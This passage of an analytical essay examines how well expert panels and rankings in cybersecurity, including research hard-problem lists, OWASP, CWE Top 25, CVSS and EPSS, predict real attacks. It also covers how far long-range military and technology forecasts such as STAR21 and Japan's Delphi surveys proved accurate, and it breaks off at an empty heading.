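The 2005 panel also gave usability no entry, though it mentioned poor user interfaces as a cause of trouble. In 2001 Landwehr, working alone, had listed ten unsolved problems, including security controls that people misconfigure because the interfaces are too complex. The 2009 roadmap added usable security. Its participants included Landwehr and Mary Ellen Zurko, whom the National Academies credit with defining the field of user-centred security in 1996. This fits the view that a panel's members shape its agenda, though the subject was also growing and might have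 been added without them.

### How the lists affected funding

The Council wanted its lists to guide the agencies' research plans, and by its own account the first one did. The National Academies, citing a personal communication from Landwehr, report that individual programme officers used the lists to defend their funding decisions. An officer who wanted to fund work on insider threats, for example, could point out that the government's main research funders had already listed them among the hardest problems. This was a strong argument inside an agency because the Council's members included the Defense Department, the CIA and the National Science Foundation. With a fixed budget, protecting the listed topics would tend to leave less money for other topics.

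This is good reason to think that the lists had influence, but it is not evidence that the problems on them were well chosen. Nobody knows what the agencies would have funded without the lists. The people who commissioned them already controlled much of the money and chose problems that mattered to their own agencies, so they might have paid for the same research anyway.

It is hard to assign credit for progress against denial-of-service attacks. The problem was on the first list, and the Council wrote in 2005 that government research begun in the late 1990s had led to limited commercial protection. The National Academies attribute the large providers' later safety to technology and to investment in many locations and large pools of internet addresses. Attacks in the early 2000s had cut off millions of users, so these companies had a strong reason to invest whether or not the problem was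 on a list.

A list can also make its own topics look more important over time, because researchers move into funded topics and the next panel recruits from among them. Overlapping membership makes this plausible here. Zurko took part in 2009 and sat on the 2025 committee with William Scherlis, who had co-written another list, *Science of Security Hard Problems*, in 2012. Such members are useful because they remember what has already failed, but choosing them makes it harder for a topic that was never funded to find a supporter.

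Comparing Landwehr's solo list with the Council's 2005 list gives a rough idea of what a panel adds. About half of his ten problems, including privacy, denial of service, detecting intrusions and measuring the costs and benefits of security, have counterparts on the Council's list. The Council spent more than two years on its list, which adds identity management and insider threats but omits manageable security. Landwehr belonged to the same research community, so the overlap is weak evidence that either list was right. Still, a funder could reasonably ask how much better a long committee process is than separate lists from a few experts.

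A fairer test would need a record of what the panel rejected. If the Council had published the ten problems that came closest to making the list, someone could now compare how much money the listed and rejected problems received and how many of the results people use. Officials could go further by choosing at random between topics a panel considers equally good, then tracking both the chosen and the rejected topics. Even that would take a decade or more, and a useful result in one topic might depend on work in another.

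The longevity of a panel's problems doesn't show whether it chose well, either. *Ware to Start?* recommends the Ware report to students because the problems it identified were still valid some 30 years later. That could show the task force's foresight, or it could show how little progress researchers had made. The Council's selection rule creates the same ambiguity, because it admitted only problems unlikely to be solved soon without a major effort. If one of them stays unsolved, the panel can say that it was as hard as expected or that nobody made the effort. Broad wording also helps a problem last. A panel that wrote only "build secure software" in 1970 would still look right today, but it would have given funders almost no guidance.

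The 2005 panel partly avoided this by saying how to measure progress on each problem. An identity system should handle millions of users and withdraw a person's access almost immediately. A system for tracing the origin of information should keep track of data in systems that process petabytes, or millions of gigabytes, a day. A later committee could have reported which of these measures researchers had met in the laboratory and which worked in ordinary use. The National Academies described progress in more general terms, so even this list has never been fully scored against its own measures.

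## Expert rankings compared with attack data

Cybersecurity also has rankings that people can check within months or a few years, because testers, software makers and defenders keep records of flaws and attacks. The OWASP Top 10 and the CWE Top 25 rank weaknesses, which are general types of mistake in software. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) scores vulnerabilities, which are individual flaws in particular products. All three combine expert judgment with counts, and some figures that look like plain data include that judgment.

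### The OWASP Top 10

OWASP, a non-profit foundation, publishes a list of the ten most serious security risks in web applications. The eighth edition, *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025), uses test results for more than 2.8 million applications, supplied by 12 named organisations and some anonymous donors. For each weakness, the organisers calculated the share of applications with at least one instance. They ignored repeats because automated tools count every instance, while human testers tend to report a weakness once.

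The organisers filled eight of the ten places from these data and used a survey of practitioners for the other two. The 2025 survey had 221 respondents, according to longform.social's *Software supply chain risks join the OWASP top 10 list*, so it was much larger than a small panel. In both recent editions, the survey's choices differed sharply from the test results:

| Edition | Survey's choice | Place | Test data |
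|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Server-side request forgery | 10th | Fairly rare, despite above-average test coverage |
| 2021 | Poor security logging and monitoring | 9th | Under-represented |
| 2025 | Software supply chain failures | 3rd | Fewest occurrences of any category |
| 2025 | Poor security logging and alerting | 9th | Under-represented |

OWASP keeps the survey because test data describe the past. Researchers need time to find a new kind of flaw and devise a test for it, and toolmakers can then take weeks to years to add the test to their products. Testers may never be able to detect some risks reliably.

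This is a good reason to include supply chain failures, which OWASP believes are rare in the data because they are hard to test for. It is a weaker reason to include server-side request forgery, in which an attacker tricks a server into sending requests for them. In 2021, testers were already looking for that flaw more than for most others, and they seldom found it. Contrast Security, which contributed to the 2021 edition, still credits the survey with alerting the organisers to the threat.

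The eight places based on data also depend on expert opinion. Misconfiguration ranks second and cryptographic failures fourth, even though misconfiguration affected an average of 3.00 per cent of applications and cryptographic failures 3.80 per cent. The organisers combined these rates with scores for ease of attack and technical harm from CVSS, a scoring system that specialists designed.

OWASP also warned, outside its top ten, about developers trusting AI-generated code too much. Tanya Janca, one of the list's lead authors, told longform.social that the team had no data showing that such code was significantly riskier than human-written code, but added the warning because of professional experience and community feedback. Keeping the warning separate lets readers see that it is based on opinion.

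### The CWE Top 25 before and after 2019

MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of more than 900 types of weakness. For MITRE's *2011 CWE/SANS Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Errors*, 28 voters rated 41 nominated weaknesses on how common they were, how much they mattered and how likely attackers were to exploit them. The voters included developers, makers of scanning tools, consultants, officials and professors. The organisers used a formula to convert each voter's ratings into scores out of 100, then averaged the scores.

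Some places on the list were almost tied. Fifth place scored 76.9, sixth 76.8 and tenth 73.8. If voters' scores for each item had a standard deviation of 15 points and their errors were independent, the difference between two items' averages would have a standard error of about 4 points, which is larger than the 3.1-point gap between fifth and tenth.

MITRE's *2011 CWE/SANS Top 25 Questions & Answers* (2011) defended the use of a survey on the grounds that nobody had published detailed enough statistics. Eight years later, MITRE replaced the voters with a formula. MITRE's *2019 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Errors* (2019) used about 25,000 public vulnerability records from 2017 and 2018. Each weakness's score was

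score = 100 × F × S

where F is the number of vulnerabilities the weakness caused and S is their average CVSS score, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. MITRE called the old method "labor-intensive and subjective", according to Dark Reading's *MITRE Releases 2019 List of Top 25 Software Weaknesses*.

Only nine of the 25 weaknesses appear on both the 2011 and 2019 lists. Part of the difference comes from labelling, because the 2019 list uses some broad types where the 2011 voters chose specific ones. MITRE identifies four such cases, and counting them as matches raises the overlap to 13.

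A comparison with real attacks became possible after 2021, when CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, began publishing a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses List Insights* applied the Top 25 formula to 182 vulnerabilities from this catalogue, all published between June 2024 and June 2025. The table shows how some weaknesses ranked each time, with a dash for those outside the list:

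| Weakness | 2011 vote | 2019 records | 2025 records | Exploited flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command injection (running an attacker's text as a system command) | 2 | 11 | 9 | 1 |
| Use after free (using memory that the program has released) | – | 7 | 7 | 2 |
| Missing authentication (no identity check on a sensitive function) | 5 | 36 | 21 | 4 |
| Unsafe deserialisation (rebuilding program objects from untrusted data) | – | 23 | 15 | 5 |
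| Path traversal (reaching files outside the permitted folder) | 13 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| Cross-site scripting (planting code in a page that others view) | 4 | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| SQL injection (slipping commands into a database query) | 1 | 6 | 2 | – |
| Cross-site request forgery (making a user's browser send an unwanted request) | 12 | 9 | 3 | – |

The voters ranked missing authentication fifth, which looks much better than the formula's ranking of 36th. In the 2019 data, this weakness had an average severity of 8.5, higher than the 8.0 of the top-ranked weakness. But it had only 66 records, compared with 3,545 for the top-ranked weakness, so its score was only about a fiftieth as high. MITRE acknowledged that the formula favours coding mistakes, which can occur many times in one program, over design flaws, which may occur only once.

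*Measurements of the Most Significant* (2021) proposed taking the logarithm of the frequency twice to stop very common weaknesses from dominating. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Methodology* (2025) still multiplies by the plain frequency.

The voters did worse on other weaknesses. They left out use after free and unsafe deserialisation, and their list included only four of the ten weaknesses most exploited in 2024–25, compared with nine in the 2025 Top 25. This comparison is unfair to the voters, who weren't trying to predict attacks 14 years ahead. MITRE thought use after free and unsafe deserialisation had both probably risen by 2019 because attackers had become better at exploiting them. The 2025 list also had an advantage because MITRE took the exploited flaws from the same set of records and ranked them with the same formula.

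### Precision and recall

Recall and precision measure how well a list picks out its targets. Recall is the share of the targets that the list includes, and precision is the share of the list's entries that are targets. If the targets are the ten most exploited weaknesses, the 2025 Top 25 has a recall of 90 per cent (9/10) and a precision of 36 per cent (9/25). With only ten targets, no list of 25 could have a precision above 40 per cent. Listing all 900 or so weaknesses would raise recall to 100 per cent but cut precision to about 1 per cent.

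Neither measure accounts for the order of the entries. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) gives the number of exploited vulnerabilities for each entry. Seven of the 25 had none, including those ranked third and fourth, while command injection, ranked ninth, had 20. The rank correlation between an entry's place and its number of exploited vulnerabilities is only about 0.33. The Top 25 therefore covers the most exploited weaknesses well, but its order is a poor guide to which of them attackers use most.

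The ranking of exploited weaknesses is unstable lower down. MITRE's *CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses List Methodology* explains that the list stops at ten because the next weakness had only four records, and a single extra record could change the order.

These records also provide a partial check on OWASP's 2021 survey. The practitioners picked server-side request forgery, which later became more prominent in the data, rising from 30th in MITRE's 2019 ranking to 19th in 2024 before slipping to 22nd in 2025. But it had no known exploited vulnerabilities among those published in the year to June 2025. One year without any is weak evidence that they chose badly, and the 2025 OWASP list doesn't settle the question because it merges this risk into broken access control.

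Changes in labelling can also be mistaken for changes in danger. Until 2025, MITRE converted every record to a simplified set of 130 weaknesses. When it stopped, specific types of buffer overflow (writing past the end of a block of memory) entered the list. MITRE also found that one organisation, with 1,884 of the records selected for review, often listed both a specific weakness and the broader type it belonged to. These duplicates considerably affected the ranking until MITRE removed them. The counts still depend on human judgment, because someone has to decide what caused each flaw.

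### How votes became a severity formula

CVSS scores run from 0 to 10, and companies and governments use them to decide which vulnerabilities to fix first. A specialist group maintains the system under FIRST, an international association of incident response teams. *CVSS-SIG Version 2 History* (Reid, Mell and Scarfone, 2007) describes how the group developed the second version.

Members first agreed on rules for ordering vulnerabilities. One was that stealing or altering data should count somewhat more than making a system unavailable. Some argued that altering data should also count more than stealing it, but the group never reached consensus on this. Members voted to give harm 60 per cent of the weight and difficulty of attack 40 per cent, because this was close to the first version's 57 and 43 per cent. Those earlier figures reflected only how far each part of the old formula could vary.

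A statistician then looked for an equation to fit the rules. In the first draft, the harm score was

10.41 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]

where C, I and A stand for the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Each was 0 for no loss, 0.275 for partial loss and 0.66 for complete loss. A flaw that caused complete loss of one and no loss of the others scored 6.87, against a target of 7. The statistician had found 0.275 and 0.66 by "trial and error". A later draft tried equal weights for harm and difficulty.

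For version 3 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, released in 2015, the specialists described real vulnerabilities using eight characteristics, such as whether an attacker needs a password, and gave each vulnerability a severity level. They then hired mathematicians to find an equation whose scores matched those levels. Mell, Spring and colleagues (2022) point out in *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation* that the specialists labelled only a small number of the 2,592 possible combinations of characteristics. The official specification doesn't explain the equation's constants or why it raises one term to the 15th power, and the specialists didn't publish enough data for others to repeat the work.

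Mell and colleagues tested the formula by asking 12 members of the same group to compare 66 combinations that cover 90 per cent of published vulnerabilities. They merged the answers by voting, then looked for the scores that matched the merged order and were closest to the official ones. The official scores differed from these by 0.13 points on average and 0.40 at most. Many sets of scores can match the same order, so choosing the closest one makes the formula look as good as possible. Still, the test shows that the formula represents its makers' opinions fairly well. It can't show whether those opinions are right, or whether 12 specialists from outside the group would share them.

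People also apply the system inconsistently. When researchers asked 59 users to score vulnerabilities they had scored before, 68 per cent gave different severity ratings.

### Severity and the chance of attack

*CVSS: Ubiquitous and Broken* argues that the CVSS formula lacks justification and that its scores do not correlate with which vulnerabilities attackers exploit. Defenders of CVSS usually reply that it was never meant to predict attacks. Mell and colleagues describe the base score, which is the one most people use, as a measure of severity independent of any particular setting. A flaw that is very damaging and easy to exploit can therefore score high even if no attacker cares about the software it is in.

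Many users ignore this distinction. Security researchers at Carnegie Mellon University complained that too many organisations treat base scores as a measure of their own risk (TechTarget, *CERT/CC's Art Manion says CVSS scoring needs to be replaced*). A member of Intel's security team argued that this misuse was a basic failure of vulnerability management, not a fault in CVSS (Dailydave mailing list, *CVSS is the worst compression algorithm ever*, 2019). That is a fair defence of the formula, but official rules have encouraged the misuse. For instance, the payment card industry has required merchants to show that their systems have no vulnerability scoring 4.0 or more.

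FIRST also publishes a score designed to predict attacks, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS). A statistical model trained on records of past attacks estimates the probability that attackers will try to exploit a vulnerability within the next 30 days. FIRST compared the two systems on 139,473 vulnerabilities, of which 3,852 showed signs of exploitation in October 2023:

| Fix everything with | Share to fix | Recall | Precision |
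|---|---|---|---|
| A CVSS score of 7 or more | 57.4% | 82.2% | 4.0% |
| An EPSS probability of 10% or more | 2.7% | 63.2% | 65.2% |

Choosing vulnerabilities at random would give a precision of 2.8 per cent. High CVSS scores therefore have some connection with exploitation, but selecting by them is less than 50 per cent more precise than chance. EPSS misses more of the exploited vulnerabilities than CVSS does but requires about a twentieth of the work.

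The comparison favours EPSS in that its estimates change as new evidence appears, such as published attack code, whereas a base score normally stays fixed. EPSS is also trained on the same kind of attack records that FIRST uses to test it, so it will tend to miss attacks that are absent from those records. FIRST released a fourth version in March 2025, so the figures don't describe the current model.

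CISA's catalogue lists only flaws that attackers have already exploited, so its precision is close to perfect by definition, but the first victims get no warning. It had grown to 1,484 entries by the end of 2025, according to SecurityBrief. Pogorelec (2026), in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*, reports figures from the security company Rapid7 that show how little time defenders have, so waiting for confirmation may mean acting too late.

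Official advice has moved away from ranking vulnerabilities by severity alone. According to *CISA Retires Weekly Vulnerability Bulletin in Risk-Based Pivot* (Kovacs, 2026), CISA has directed US federal agencies to prioritise vulnerabilities by real-world risk and decided to end its weekly vulnerability bulletin in September 2026. Specialists still maintain CVSS, a severity scoring system, and released version 4.0 in 2023. OWASP couldn't use that version for its 2025 list because it no longer lets users easily separate the scores for harm and ease of attack.

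A research funder needs different evidence from someone deciding what to patch this week, because a funder who looks only at this year's attacks might spend several years on a weakness that attackers no longer exploit. Zorz (2026), in *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes*, reports that CISA wants software makers to remove recurring weaknesses at the source, to take some of the burden off defenders. For that purpose, a common weakness can deserve attention even if attackers currently prefer another.

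### What the records miss

The experts' rankings and the attack data can disagree because the data are wrong. Public vulnerability records usually leave out flaws in online services, flaws in software that an organisation wrote for its own use, and flaws fixed before release. They also reflect what researchers are good at finding. Fuzzing, which means feeding a program large amounts of unusual input until it crashes, turns up many memory errors but few missing identity checks.

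CISA's catalogue has a different gap, because it omits attacks that nobody has noticed and connected with a published vulnerability. MITRE explains that part of a cross-site request forgery happens outside the victim organisation's network, where its monitoring may not detect it. Attacks that bypass permission checks can also look like ordinary use, and a slow attack that exhausts a system's resources may go undetected. At least four of the seven Top 25 weaknesses with no known exploited flaws are of these kinds, so their absence from the catalogue is weak evidence that the ranking was wrong. An attacker who logs in with a stolen password may not need a software flaw, so the catalogue can't show how common such attacks are.

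Acting on expert warnings also distorts the attack records, because it prevents attacks. Suppose experts flag 100 vulnerabilities, and attackers would exploit 20 of them if nobody acted. If everyone patches 15 of those 20 before the attacks begin, the records will show only five exploited vulnerabilities. The experts' precision will appear to be 5 per cent instead of 20, and it will appear even lower if defenders patch more of the 20.

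Warnings can also increase the number of recorded attacks. Defenders look harder for attacks on a flaw after a warning, and attackers may read the same warning and try to exploit the flaw. Without further evidence, nobody can tell which effect is larger.

In its 2025 list, OWASP reports noticeable improvements in secure design since it added insecure design to the list in 2021. It also says that standard login frameworks appear to be reducing authentication failures. The list may have encouraged these changes, but OWASP has no comparison with what companies would have done without it. Insecure design dropped from fourth place to sixth because two other categories overtook it, so the lower rank alone doesn't show that the problem has shrunk.

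Experts can't attribute every miss to people following their advice. *Four of those 'continuing to appear' CWEs contributed to 36 CVEs*, a discussion on a CWE mailing list, criticises companies for still releasing software with weaknesses that the community has publicised for 16 years. If attackers keep exploiting a well-known weakness, experts were right to warn about it, but too few people acted on the warning.

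Researchers can reduce the problem by recording attempted attacks as well as successful ones. They could leave decoy machines unpatched and watch which flaws attackers try, although attackers may lose interest in a flaw once most real machines are safe. For a stronger test, they could warn a randomly chosen group of organisations before the rest and compare how many in each group attackers broke into. Security agencies could run this test with advice they already planned to release in stages, but few could withhold an urgent warning in good conscience.

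## Technology forecasts scored years later

A research agenda has to cover a longer period than a list of software flaws to patch. A new defence technology can take 20 years or more to get from the laboratory into use, so a funder wants to know whether experts can predict developments that far ahead. Several groups have checked old forecasts against what happened. They often report a realization rate, the share of forecast developments later judged to have happened, fully or in part. Published success rates range from 14 to 89 per cent, and much of the difference comes from how people counted successes. Only two of the retrospectives below concern defence technology. The rest cover technology in general, transport or mental health, so they are indirect evidence about security.

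### STAR21, sixteen years on

In 1992 the National Research Council, which advises the US government, completed STAR21 (Strategic Technologies for the Army of the Twenty-First Century), a study for the Army. Its committees forecast developments in eight fields about 15 years ahead and described 11 research trends up to 30 years ahead. Once the period covered by the nearer forecasts had passed, the Army's chief scientist asked how good they had been. For *An Assessment of the Science and Technology Predictions in the Army's STAR21*, Lyons, Chait and Willcox (2008) asked senior Army scientists and engineers to judge the topics in their own fields.

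The review sorts 104 topics into five groups. It lists 28 as about right, including battlefield networks, sensors that use biological molecules and computer speed. Progress was faster than the committees expected on six, such as computer memory. The remaining topics split fairly evenly between those where progress was slower, those the committees got wrong and those they missed. The wrong ones included a special computer language for controlling battles and free-electron lasers that would shoot down missiles. The reviewers also graded each section from A to F. Ten of the 19 sections got a B, seven a C and two a D, and Lyons and colleagues gave a C overall.

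Some forecasts failed because the world changed. The Cold War ended while the committees were at work, and a plant built to make a promising metal composite closed for lack of sales. The committees had imagined ground radar being used to detect aircraft and missiles, but by 2008 the Army was using it to find roadside bombs. A panel of engineers could have judged these technologies well and still been wrong about what the Army would want.

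The most serious omissions were in computing. The committees did not foresee the World Wide Web, the spread of wireless communications, search engines or personal computers on every desk. Lyons and colleagues think few technologists of the time could have predicted the effects of these technologies. But the reviewers of two separate sections also said the committees had missed information security, which is harder to excuse. Willis Ware's task force had reported on it to the Defense Department in 1970, and the department had been grading secure computer products since the 1980s. Because the Army's parent department already had this knowledge, the omission looks more like a gap in the committees' expertise than a failure to predict the future.

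The count of omissions is probably somewhat too high because most reviewers received only the relevant part of a summary volume. Lyons and colleagues found that some items counted as missed, including satellite navigation and very small drones, appeared elsewhere in the study.

They also thought they saw biases from the committees' membership. If one branch of a subject had too many members, or was dominant when the committee wrote, the forecast leaned towards it and proved wrong when the field moved on. They give no specific example, so this is the impression of experienced readers rather than a measured effect.

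Timing also mattered. STAR21 took from 1988 to 1992. The US Air Force's own advisory board completed a similar study in just over a year and did foresee the internet revolution, wireless networks and handheld satellite navigation. But the board finished at the end of 1995, when the public was already using web browsers. Its success may owe more to working quickly and starting later than to any difference in the experts' skill. Lyons and colleagues recommend repeating such studies at least every ten years, finishing each within 18 months and covering fewer fields at a time.

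### Eighty-one forecasts for 2020

*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports a more favourable result. It covers 81 forecasts about land warfare, nearly all for 2020, from five works published between 1991 and 2000. The works were a magazine article, a think-tank report, a book by the defence analyst Michael O'Hanlon, the findings of a project by a group of Army officers, and a war novel by Ralph Peters, who was an Army intelligence officer when he wrote it. Because none of them came from an expert panel of the usual kind, the results show how predictable military technology was but provide little evidence about the reliability of panels.

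Kott and Perconti counted a technology as available if, by 2020, any technologically developed country had a complete system that had passed its tests, was on sale or was in at least experimental use. They did not require armies to have adopted it, because adoption also depends on wars and budgets. By this rule, the metal composite that lost its market after the Cold War might have counted as a success.

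Ten senior civilian scientists working for the Army scored the forecasts from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). Each scored only statements in fields they felt they knew, producing 637 assessments, four to ten per statement. When the scientists disagreed, Kott and Perconti chose the prevailing score, paying special attention to published evidence and to the assessors they considered most knowledgeable.

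The average score was 0.76. By a looser measure, 66 of the 81 forecasts (81 per cent) scored at least 0.5. By a looser one still, 72 (89 per cent) pointed towards a field in which researchers had made significant progress and were still spending money. These three measures are behind the claim of "76% or better" in a summary for NATO's staff college, Kott and Perconti (2025), *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?*

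The last measure is too generous for a funder. A technology can attract research money for decades because it is still not ready for use. In 2008 the STAR21 reviewers thought the electromagnetic gun, which fires projectiles with electric current instead of explosives, was still about 20 years away. The gun could pass this test for as long as laboratories made progress and received funding.

Accuracy varied a lot by category. The middle column counts the statements in the published list:

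| Category | Statements | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing and collecting information | 14 | 0.95 |
| Cyber and electronic warfare | 8 | 0.94 |
| Command and control | 16 | 0.81 |
| Weapons for targets out of sight | 12 | 0.75 |
| Protection | 3 | 0.67 |
| Vehicles, aircraft and other platforms | 19 | 0.66 |
| Weapons for targets in sight | 9 | 0.50 |

The three information categories averaged 0.87, and the four physical categories averaged 0.65. A gap this large would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.004, or 0.035 if a score of exactly 0.5 counts as a failure).

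The score of 0.94 for cyber and electronic warfare is limited evidence that experts can forecast cyber threats decades ahead, because only three of the eight statements concern attacks on computers and the information in them. The other five are about jamming, electromagnetic pulses and microwave or radio-frequency weapons. The three computer forecasts are that viruses will be able to destroy remote computers over a network, that attackers will be able to deceive an enemy's information systems, and that they will be able to overload its commanders with information. These forecasts cover only whether an attack will be possible. Someone dividing a security budget needs to know how often attacks will happen, who will suffer and what they will cost.

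Some forecasts on the list were also very safe, such as the prediction in O'Hanlon's 2000 book that "computers will be widely used on the battlefield." Others nearly contradict each other. For example, Peters expected an electromagnetic gun on an aircraft, while O'Hanlon expected no such guns on ground or air platforms. There is a similar pair about laser weapons. Both pairs fall under weapons for targets in sight, so about half of those four forecasts were bound to fail, which helps explain that category's low score.

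### Japan's surveys, twenty years on

Japan's national Delphi surveys provide the longest series of scored forecasts. They cover all of science and technology, and the first five drew between about 1,300 and 2,500 responses each, so they are not small panels. Yokoo reports that about 70 per cent of the developments described in those five surveys, published between 1971 and 1992, had happened by the ninth survey in 2009. That figure includes "partially realized" developments, which had happened in part or on some readings of the wording.

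Full realisation was much rarer. The Institute for Future Technology's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* gives the results for each survey roughly 20 years after it took place. The last column gives half credit for a partial success, as Kott and Perconti's assessors might have done:

| Survey published | Graded | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised | Score with half credit |
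|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 1989 | 28% | 36% | 36% | 46% |
| 1977 | 1994 | 21% | 63% | 16% | 53% |
| 1982 | 1999 | 20% | 51% | 29% | 46% |
| 1987 | 2004 | 16% | 55% | 29% | 44% |
| 1992 | 2009 | 10% | 58% | 32% | 39% |

The share of fully realised topics fell with every survey, from 28 to 10 per cent. The topics were getting harder, so this decline does not show that Japan's experts were getting worse. The Institute for Future Technology classed 24 per cent of topics in the first survey, but under 2 per cent in the fifth, as short-term, meaning that the experts had expected them relatively soon. Later surveys also had more topics about a technology coming into widespread use. These depend on social conditions and are difficult to judge, so graders often called them partly realised.

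A realization rate also differs from accuracy because it does not measure timing. The graders did not compare the year experts expected a development with the year it happened, because the actual year was often hard to establish. Some topics that counted as failures after 20 years were not yet due, and some that counted as successes had happened much earlier than expected. Experts in the 1992 survey expected 46 life-science topics to take until 2010 or later, but 29 of them had happened at least in part by the end of 2009. In the Japanese version of her article, Yokoo warns that it would be dangerous to feel reassured by a forecast that something will take a long time. The same warning applies to a security agency told that an attack is 20 years away.

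One accurate forecast proves little about a panel's reliability. Experts in the 1971 survey forecast that animals would be cloned from body cells in 2000, which was close to the actual date. Scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in February 1997. But in another Japanese survey, conducted shortly before that announcement, experts forecast that livestock would be cloned in 2015. They were much further off despite having 26 more years of knowledge. Yokoo suggests reading the 1971 date only as a sign that about half of the experts thought cloning was possible in the long run.

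Some of the surveys' best forecasts were in communications. In 1971, experts expected a worldwide real-time system for booking travel and hotels by 1980, and direct access to foreign databanks by 1987. The surveys never used the word "internet", but they described many of its current uses. They were less accurate on a topic closer to security. Experts in the 1992 survey expected that by 2009 better verification methods would allow programmers to develop large-scale software quickly and without errors. They rated this among the survey's 100 most important topics, but the graders recorded it as unrealised because of technical difficulty.

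The National Institute of Science and Technology Policy, which runs the surveys, has continued to check them, and in 2023 it published another assessment, Kuroki and Yokoo's *Evaluation of long-term perspectives on S&T*. Researchers graded 1,596 topics from the fifth, sixth and seventh surveys for the Institute for Future Technology's *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2022), which the policy institute commissioned. They again found that about 70 per cent had been fully or partly realised. Their method was better than before, because they first looked for press releases, news reports and other evidence, then asked specialists about the topics they couldn't settle. The sample also differed. It included 147 topics from the fifth survey because earlier graders had found them unrealised, which will have lowered the rate somewhat.

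### Other forecasts, other rules

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 innovations they thought "very likely" in the last third of the century. In *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, Albright (2002) had a panel of technologists and futurists rate the list. The panel judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely. If "very likely" means at least an 80 per cent chance, Kahn and Wiener were badly overconfident. However, about 80 per cent of their forecasts in computing and communications were correct, compared with half or fewer in every other field.

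Fye et al. (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, scored forecasts from many sources. According to Kott and Perconti, a forecast succeeded only if the event happened within 30 per cent of the forecast interval on either side of the predicted year. For a forecast made in 2000 about 2010, that means between 2007 and 2013. About 38 or 39 per cent of forecasts for the next ten years succeeded, compared with 14 per cent of longer-range forecasts. Forecasts based on expert opinion were best at predicting whether an event would happen at all, while quantitative methods, such as extending a trend, were best at predicting when.

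Fye et al. also found that forecasts were as likely to be too late as too early. This helps balance the specialist optimism in the German and Austrian surveys, although the finding covers technology forecasts in general rather than specialists' judgments of their own work.

*HSE Experts Reveal Low Accuracy of Technology Forecasts in Transportation*, from Russia's HSE University, reports another low figure, an average accuracy of no more than 25 per cent for transport forecasts from the past 50 years. Aviation and rail forecasts were the least accurate. The researchers blame both the forecasting method and the complexity of the sector. The Japanese graders also found low realization rates in transport, so the field itself probably explains part of the result.

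Few retrospectives test whether experts can predict what won't happen. This matters in security because money spent on a threat that never arrives can't be spent on one that does. Kott and Perconti describe one such retrospective, in which Parente and Anderson-Parente followed up a 1981 forecast about mental health care. The forecast predicted that nine of 18 possible developments would occur by 2011 and the other nine would not. Thirteen of the 18 predictions (72 per cent) were right. Tossing a coin for each would do at least that well about once in 21 attempts, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive.

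| Forecasts | Forecasters | Years ahead | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAR21, reviewed by Lyons and colleagues | National Research Council committees | About 15 to 30 | Army scientists judged the topic "about right" | 27% of topics; overall grade C |
| Land warfare, scored by Kott and Perconti | Individual authors, a project team and a novelist | 20 to 30 | A working system anywhere by 2020, with partial credit | 76% |
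| Japan's first five surveys | About 1,300 to 2,500 responses each | Up to 30 | Fully or partly realised about 20 years on | 64–84%; fully, 10–28% |
| Kahn and Wiener's list, reviewed by Albright | Two authors | 33 | A panel judged the forecast good and timely | Under 50%; computing, about 80% |
| Many sources, scored by Fye et al. | Mixed | 1 to 10, or 11 and over | Within 30% of the forecast interval | 38–39%, or 14% |
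| Mental health care | A Delphi panel | 30 | The development occurred, or failed to, as predicted | 72% |
| Transport, evaluated at HSE University | Mixed | Various | Average accuracy | No more than 25% |

### One study, three success rates

The same STAR21 forecasts score anywhere from 27 to about 70 per cent depending on the counting rule, so comparing these percentages between studies means little. The 28 topics that were about right make up 27 per cent of the 104. But the 104 appear to include about 24 developments that the committees had missed, whereas most other retrospectives count only what the forecasters named. Excluding the missed developments raises the rate to 28 out of about 80, or 35 per cent. Also counting every named topic except the two dozen wrong ones as at least partly realised raises it to about 70 per cent, the same as the headline figure for Japan. This last step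 is generous, since some of the slow technologies had produced nothing the Army could use.

The rule for dates makes just as much difference. Suppose someone predicted in 1996 that an armed robot would be available in 2020, and a company put one on sale in 2005. Under Kott and Perconti's rule, this forecast succeeds. Under Fye et al.'s rule, the robot would have had to appear between about 2013 and 2027, so the forecast fails because it was too pessimistic. Kott and Perconti describe their 76 per cent as far higher than the 14 per cent for long-range forecasts, but the difference in rules could account for much of the gap.

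A forecast's score also depends on when it is graded. In 2008 the STAR21 reviewers listed neural networks, programs loosely modelled on the brain, as overestimated, writing that they had "not taken hold, at least not in the Army". That was a fair judgement of a forecast about 15 years ahead. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, so anyone grading the same topic now would judge the committees much more favourably. Yokoo likewise found that the share of fully realised topics in the Japanese surveys rises as the years pass.

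None of these rates has a proper baseline. To judge whether 76 per cent is good, one would need to know how an informed outsider, or a simple rule such as "existing trends will continue", would have done on the same statements. Someone who forecasts only that computers will get faster can achieve a very high rate without special insight. In the Japanese surveys, the choice of topics lowered the rate. The organisers included some deliberately ambitious topics and some competing technologies that could not all succeed, so a rate of 100 per cent would have meant that the list was too cautious.

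The graders also had a stake in the results. The Japanese government's institute had the panels for its ninth survey judge its first five. When Kott and Perconti published their 2018 study, Kott was chief scientist of the Army Research Laboratory, Perconti was its director, and their assessors held senior technical posts in the Army. Lyons, who had once directed the same laboratory, graded STAR21's computing section with a colleague. Such people know whether a technology works, which outsiders may not. But they also manage research programmes that long-range forecasts help to justify, and they have to decide what a vague forecast meant. A low grade for STAR21 suggests that they can be severe. A fairer design would mix real forecasts with invented ones without telling the graders which were which.

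### What a hit rate leaves out

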